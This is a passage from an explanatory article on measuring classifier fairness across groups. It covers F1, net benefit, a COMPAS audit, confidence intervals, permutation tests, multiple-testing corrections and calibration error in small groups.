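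|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.394 | 0.444 | 0.070 | 0.000 |
| 25% | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.050 | −0.200 |
| 50% | 0.350 | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.800 |

At a threshold probability of 10%, flagging everyone would be better than using the classifier in Group A, but the classifier is useful in Group B. At 50%, where a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, the classifier is useful in Group A but slightly worse than flagging nobody in Group B. F1 doesn't show that the classifier's usefulness in each group depends on the threshold probability.

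Net benefit can also disagree with F1 about which model is better within a single group. Every model then has the same base rate, so the base rate cannot cause differences between their F1-scores, but F1 may still weigh their errors badly. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, compare four hypothetical cancer tests. Doctors in the example would do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer, so the threshold probability is 10%.

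| Recall | False positive rate | F1, base rate 20% | Net benefit, base rate 20% | Net benefit, base rate 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.111 | 0.044 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.144 | 0.041 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.146 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.151 | 0.036 |

At a base rate of 20%, F1 is highest for the first test, while net benefit is highest for the last. Switching from the first to the last would lead to 4,220 more biopsies and find 780 more cancers per 10,000 people. That is about five extra biopsies for each extra cancer found, well within what the doctors accept. At a base rate of 9%, the same switch would require about twelve extra biopsies for each extra cancer found, and the first test becomes the better choice.

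Net benefit therefore also depends on the base rate, which is its highest possible value. This makes it misleading to compare net benefit directly between groups. At a threshold probability of 10%, the classifier's net benefit is 0.394 in Group A and 0.070 in Group B, even though its error rates are identical in both. Some researchers divide net benefit by the base rate so that its maximum is always 1, but the groups still differ, at 0.789 and 0.700. Van Calster and colleagues note that decision scientists object to this standardised version because the base rate is part of a model's clinical value.

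Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out another problem. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 in every group, although it does more harm where the disease is more common. They propose a version that includes this existing burden:

Subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

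Here λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully removes the harm of the disease). A group with no disease scores 1, and a group in which everyone is sick and untreated scores 0.

They applied it to models that predict type 2 diabetes, using data on 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a large health study. People at high risk would join a diet and exercise programme. Without any programme, subgroup net benefit was 0.9801 for white people and 0.9380 for Asian people, who developed diabetes more often. With a model that used ethnicity as an input, net benefit rose to 0.9808 and 0.9435. Both groups gained, and the gap narrowed because Asian people gained more.

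Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but the unnecessary treatment left both groups worse off. Someone looking only at the size of the gap could not have told this policy from the useful model. Comparing each group's score with and without the policy reveals the difference, because the group's base rate is the same in both cases.

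## How should an evaluator test and report a gap in F1 between groups?

An evaluator who has the four counts for each group can separate the effect of the base rate from the effect of unequal errors. The next step is to allow for chance, which is easy to get wrong. A small group may contain too few positives to support a conclusion, and a statistically significant difference in F1 can result from different base rates rather than different errors. COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, is a good example because its counts are public.

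### An audit of COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where the counts come from. Reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. They treated a score of 5 or more ("medium" or "high") on the 1-to-10 scale as a flag because, according to the guide from COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, such scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. The positive class is a new arrest within two years.

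| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,369 | 505 |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
| True negatives | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| Recall | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| False positive rate | 0.448 | 0.235 |
| Precision | 0.630 | 0.591 |
| F1, new arrest as positive class | 0.672 | 0.555 |
| F1, no new arrest as positive class | 0.597 | 0.738 |
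| Youden's J | 0.272 | 0.288 |

COMPAS has a false positive rate nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, yet someone who read the lower F1 as a sign of bias would conclude that it is biased against white defendants. If "no new arrest" is the positive class, the order of the F1-scores reverses. Youden's J, which does not depend on the base rate, is almost the same in both groups.

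Both F1-scores are also poor. Flagging every defendant would give an F1 of 0.679 for Black defendants and 0.565 for white defendants, slightly higher than the COMPAS F1 in each group. COMPAS scores do contain some information, because their J is above the 0 that flagging everyone would give, but F1 does not show this here.

Swapping the base rates and the error rates one at a time splits the F1 gap of 0.117 into two parts:

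| | Base rate 0.514 | Base rate 0.394 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates for Black defendants | 0.672 (actual) | 0.597 |
| Error rates for white defendants | 0.599 | 0.555 (actual) |

The base rates account for 0.075 of the gap if they change first and 0.044 if they change second. The average is 0.059, about half, and the error rates account for the other half. Each part has the same sign in both orders, so the average is a fair summary.

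With a reference base rate of 0.5 for both groups, F1 is 0.664 for Black defendants and 0.595 for white defendants. White defendants would have the higher score only at reference base rates below about 0.25, well below either group's actual base rate. Above that point, the choice of reference affects the size of the remaining gap but not its direction.

COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, and the base rates explain much less of this difference. If COMPAS had made errors at the same overall rates in both groups, the shares flagged would have differed by about 4 percentage points instead of 24.

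### What the COMPAS counts can and cannot settle

COMPAS has both a higher recall and a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, but J is similar for both groups. As with the chest X-ray model, one threshold probably falls at different points on two similar ROC curves. ProPublica also found that, given two defendants of the same race, COMPAS correctly ranked who would reoffend sooner about 62.3% of the time for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants, which fits this explanation. The audit therefore gives little reason to think COMPAS ranks one group much worse than the other, but it does show that the two groups experienced different kinds of mistakes.

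The table can't show whether a difference between groups is unfair. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, as ProPublica summarises it in a reply to the company's criticism, is that the tool sorts Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) notes that several papers have since rejected the claim that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Both sides can accept every number in the table and still disagree about which numbers matter.

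The threshold also affects the result. When the reporters counted only "high" scores as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false flag, instead of about twice as likely.

Finally, the counts depend on the accuracy of the records. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found that 3.75% had errors from matching a defendant to the wrong records. Unequal policing could also have distorted the arrest labels.

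### Intervals for error rates

Even with perfect records, a test set is only a sample, and another sample would give slightly different rates. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples.

The width of recall's interval depends on the number of positives, because recall is calculated from positives alone. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, and recall is 0.80 in both. But Group A has 500 sick people, which gives an interval of 0.76 to 0.83, while Group B has only 100, which gives 0.71 to 0.87. The width of the false positive rate's interval similarly depends on the number of negatives.

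Accuracy can hide this problem because it uses everyone in the group. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 22,281 chest X-rays to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. For the 1,164 images of Black patients, accuracy was 0.83 ± 0.02, but recall was 0.60 ± 0.06.

These intervals, and those for Groups A and B, use the Wilson method. For a rate p measured on n cases, the limits are:

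(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when a rate is 0 or 1. If a classifier flags none of 50 healthy people, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the false positive rate were certainly 0. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from 0 to 0.07.

For COMPAS, the Wilson intervals are narrow because both groups are large:

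| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.700 to 0.740 | 0.491 to 0.554 |
| False positive rate | 0.426 to 0.472 | 0.214 to 0.257 |

Neither pair of intervals comes close to overlapping, so the differences in error rates are very unlikely to be due to chance. J is 0.017 higher for white defendants, but the interval for that difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, so there may be no real difference in J.

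### Intervals for F1

F1 is not a proportion of any fixed set of cases, so the Wilson formula does not apply directly. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, start instead with the Jaccard index, TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is a proportion. They calculate its Wilson interval, with n equal to TP + FP + FN, and convert each limit x to an F1-score with the formula 2x / (1 + x).

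In simulations with small test sets, this method's intervals contained the true F1 about as often as they should. The textbook method's intervals contained it too rarely, and sometimes extended above 1 or below 0. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a language model had to find the posts on a software forum that made a suggestion. Only 87 of the 833 test posts were suggestions, and the interval for an F1 of 0.740 ran from 0.669 to 0.801.

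For COMPAS, the method gives F1 intervals of 0.655 to 0.688 for Black defendants and 0.527 to 0.582 for white defendants. It does not cover the difference between two F1-scores, but the evaluator can add the two sampling variances because no defendant belongs to both groups. This gives an interval of about 0.085 to 0.149 for the gap of 0.117. A similar calculation gives 0.04 to 0.10 for the gap of 0.069 at a reference base rate of 0.5, so the part of the gap that comes from unequal errors is also too large to attribute to chance.

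The bootstrap avoids this algebra and works for almost any metric. The evaluator draws people at random from each group, with replacement, to make a sample as large as the original group. The evaluator then computes the metric for each group and the difference between the two values, and repeats the whole process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. In small groups, Sutariya and Petersen draw positives and negatives separately, so that samples rarely lack one of the classes.

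The bootstrap cannot make up for too little data, though. Suppose a group has eight sick people and the classifier finds all of them. Every bootstrap sample will then have a recall of 1, so the bootstrap interval for recall has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.68 to 1. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples, which are common when groups combine several characteristics.

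### When a significant gap is only a difference in base rates

The interval for F1 is 0.82 to 0.87 in Group A and 0.52 to 0.66 in Group B. The gap is therefore statistically significant, although the classifier has the same error rates in both groups. A larger sample would make the gap more significant. The test result is correct, because the F1-scores do differ.

The permutation test, a popular significance test, adds a second problem. The evaluator pools the two groups, shuffles the group labels at random, and recomputes the gap many times. If few of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, the evaluator concludes that chance is unlikely to explain it. But shuffling treats the groups as interchangeable in every respect, including their base rates. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) that the test is exact only for the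 hypothesis that the groups' data have identical distributions. Evaluators usually want to test the narrower hypothesis that the model performs equally well in both groups.

The distinction matters even for metrics that do not depend on the base rate. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people with base rates of 80% and 20%, and a classifier that was right 90% of the time for positives and negatives alike. They tested for a difference in the false negative rate at the 5% level. Since there was no real difference, a sound test should have reported one in about 5% of the simulations:

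| Method | Share of simulations with a false finding |
|---|---|
| Shuffling group labels | 12.2% |
| Basic bootstrap | 10.8% |
| Shuffling with a studentised gap | 4.9% |

Plain shuffling went wrong because one group had about 160 positives and the other about 40, which made the second group's false negative rate much noisier. Shuffling gave each group about 100 positives, so the shuffled gaps varied less than gaps between the original groups would, and this made an ordinary gap look unusual.

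Studentising solves this by dividing each gap, real or shuffled, by an estimate of its own standard error. Sutariya and Petersen use this version of the test in their meval toolbox. It works with any metric, but it does not make F1 a measure of unequal errors. Given enough data, it would still find a significant gap in ordinary F1 between Groups A and B. To compare errors, an evaluator should test recall and the false positive rate, or F1 at a reference base rate.

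DiCiccio and colleagues describe another solution: shuffle the group labels separately among the positives and among the negatives, so that each group keeps its own base rate. For yes-or-no predictions, this tests the hypothesis that both error rates are equal across groups.

The expected F1 gap is no longer zero with this kind of shuffling. If COMPAS had the same error rates for Black and white defendants, their base rates alone would produce a gap of about 0.063, and 95% of shuffles would give a gap between roughly 0.04 and 0.09. The actual gap of 0.117 is well outside that range. For Groups A and B, the shuffled gaps would centre on the actual gap of about 0.25, so the test would correctly find no evidence of unequal errors.

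### Testing many groups

An evaluator who tests many groups will find some significant gaps by chance. With 41 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 88%. Comparing every pair makes this worse, because 41 groups form 820 pairs.

Testing only the largest gap does not avoid the problem, because the evaluator chose it for its size. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, therefore tests every pair of groups and applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next smallest below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The audit ignored gaps of less than five percentage points, a limit set in advance.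 Its largest gap was well above that limit but was not statistically significant.

Comparing each group with a single reference population requires far fewer tests. Bissoto and colleagues compare each group with all the other patients. meval compares each group with people who differ from it on every characteristic that defines it. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 and over, leaving out younger men and older women. Readers need to know which comparison the evaluator used, because the same group can look different under each one.

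Bissoto and colleagues also show why it helps to test several metrics. They used an algorithm to sort the chest X-rays into 15 groups of similar images, in which the share of enlarged hearts ranged from 8% to 61%. In 11 groups, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images, which could have been an effect of the base rates. But recall also differed significantly in 7 groups and specificity in 10, so base rates could not explain all the differences. AUROC differed significantly in only one group.

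### When there are too few positives to tell

A gap that is not significant may still be real. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an auditing method on synthetic patients with 16 diseases. They measured the larger of the gaps in recall and the false positive rate between groups defined by characteristics such as race or access to food:

| Characteristic | Average gap | Positives in the smallest group | Diseases with a significant gap |
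|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0 of 16 |

The race gap was larger than the food security gap but significant for fewer diseases, because the smallest racial group had so few positives. The result for age does not show that the model treats age groups equally. Roy and colleagues calculate that with 30 positives, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more.

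They call this limit the minimum detectable effect. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap in recall, it is approximately:

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the expected recall and n is the number of positives in the smaller group. For Group B, with a recall of 0.80 and 100 positives, the formula gives 0.16, so a real difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected.

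Before collecting data, the evaluator can also work out how many positives the test will need. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, give a formula and apply it to published face recognition results. One algorithm recognised 65.0% of Asian women and 79.8% of Asian men, a gap that would take 154 cases per group to detect. The rates for Black women and men were 85.6% and 86.8%, a smaller gap that would take 13,708 cases per group. By the same formula, telling a recall of 0.70 from one of 0.80 takes about 320 positives per group. If one person in ten is positive, the evaluator must test about 3,200 people from each group.

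Real test sets often fall far short of this. Petersen and colleagues trained a model to predict which young offenders in Catalonia would reoffend, and evaluated it on 41 overlapping groups, each with at least 100 people in the test set. About a third of the young people in the data reoffended, so a group of 100 would typically contain about 34 positives. Estimates for the small groups were so uncertain that the researchers considered reliable statements about fairness "near-impossible". In a second study, on predicting depression, every group had at least 2,000 people, and the researchers could identify clear differences.

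One recommendation is to report an interval for every group and let experts in the field judge which differences matter. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) suggests treating a group that is too small to test as unresolved, rather than as having no gap. In its simulations, a deliberately created gap of 0.15 was detected about 9% of the time in groups of 5, the smallest size, and about 95% of the time in groups of 120. For an unresolved group, the evaluator can collect more data, merge similar groups, or look for other evidence of harm, such as how the model uses information related to group membership.

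### Calibration error in small groups

Small groups cause a different problem when the evaluator checks whether risk scores are calibrated. To compute the usual measure, expected calibration error, the evaluator sorts people into bins by risk score. In each bin, the evaluator takes the difference between the average score and the share of people who are actually positive, then averages the absolute values of these differences across bins.

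Even a perfectly calibrated model gets an error above zero, because chance differences in opposite directions cannot cancel. The average chance difference is 0.12 in a bin of 10 people who each have a 50% risk, and 0.013 in a bin of 1,000 such people. Risk scores can therefore seem much less accurate for a small group than for a large one, even when the model is equally well calibrated for both.

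Petersen and colleagues propose a measure that corrects for most of this bias. It subtracts an estimate of the error expected by chance and adjusts the number of bins to the data, with at least 10 people in each. In their simulations, it depended less on sample size than the usual measures. Small groups still need intervals, because the correction does not make their results less noisy.

### What to report

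Laws may require results for each group without saying how to measure them. Barr and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires the documentation of high-risk systems to cover performance for specific groups, but leaves developers with little practical guidance. A reader can check the cause of an F1 gap if the evaluator reports:

- the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in each group, including groups too small to test
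- which class is positive
- the threshold, how the evaluator chose it, and whether it is the same for every group
- recall and the false positive rate in each group, with intervals
- F1 at each group's own base rate and at a shared reference base rate, with the reason for choosing that reference
- AUROC and calibration in each group, using a calibration measure that allows for group size
- the source of the labels, and any reason to think they are less accurate for some groups
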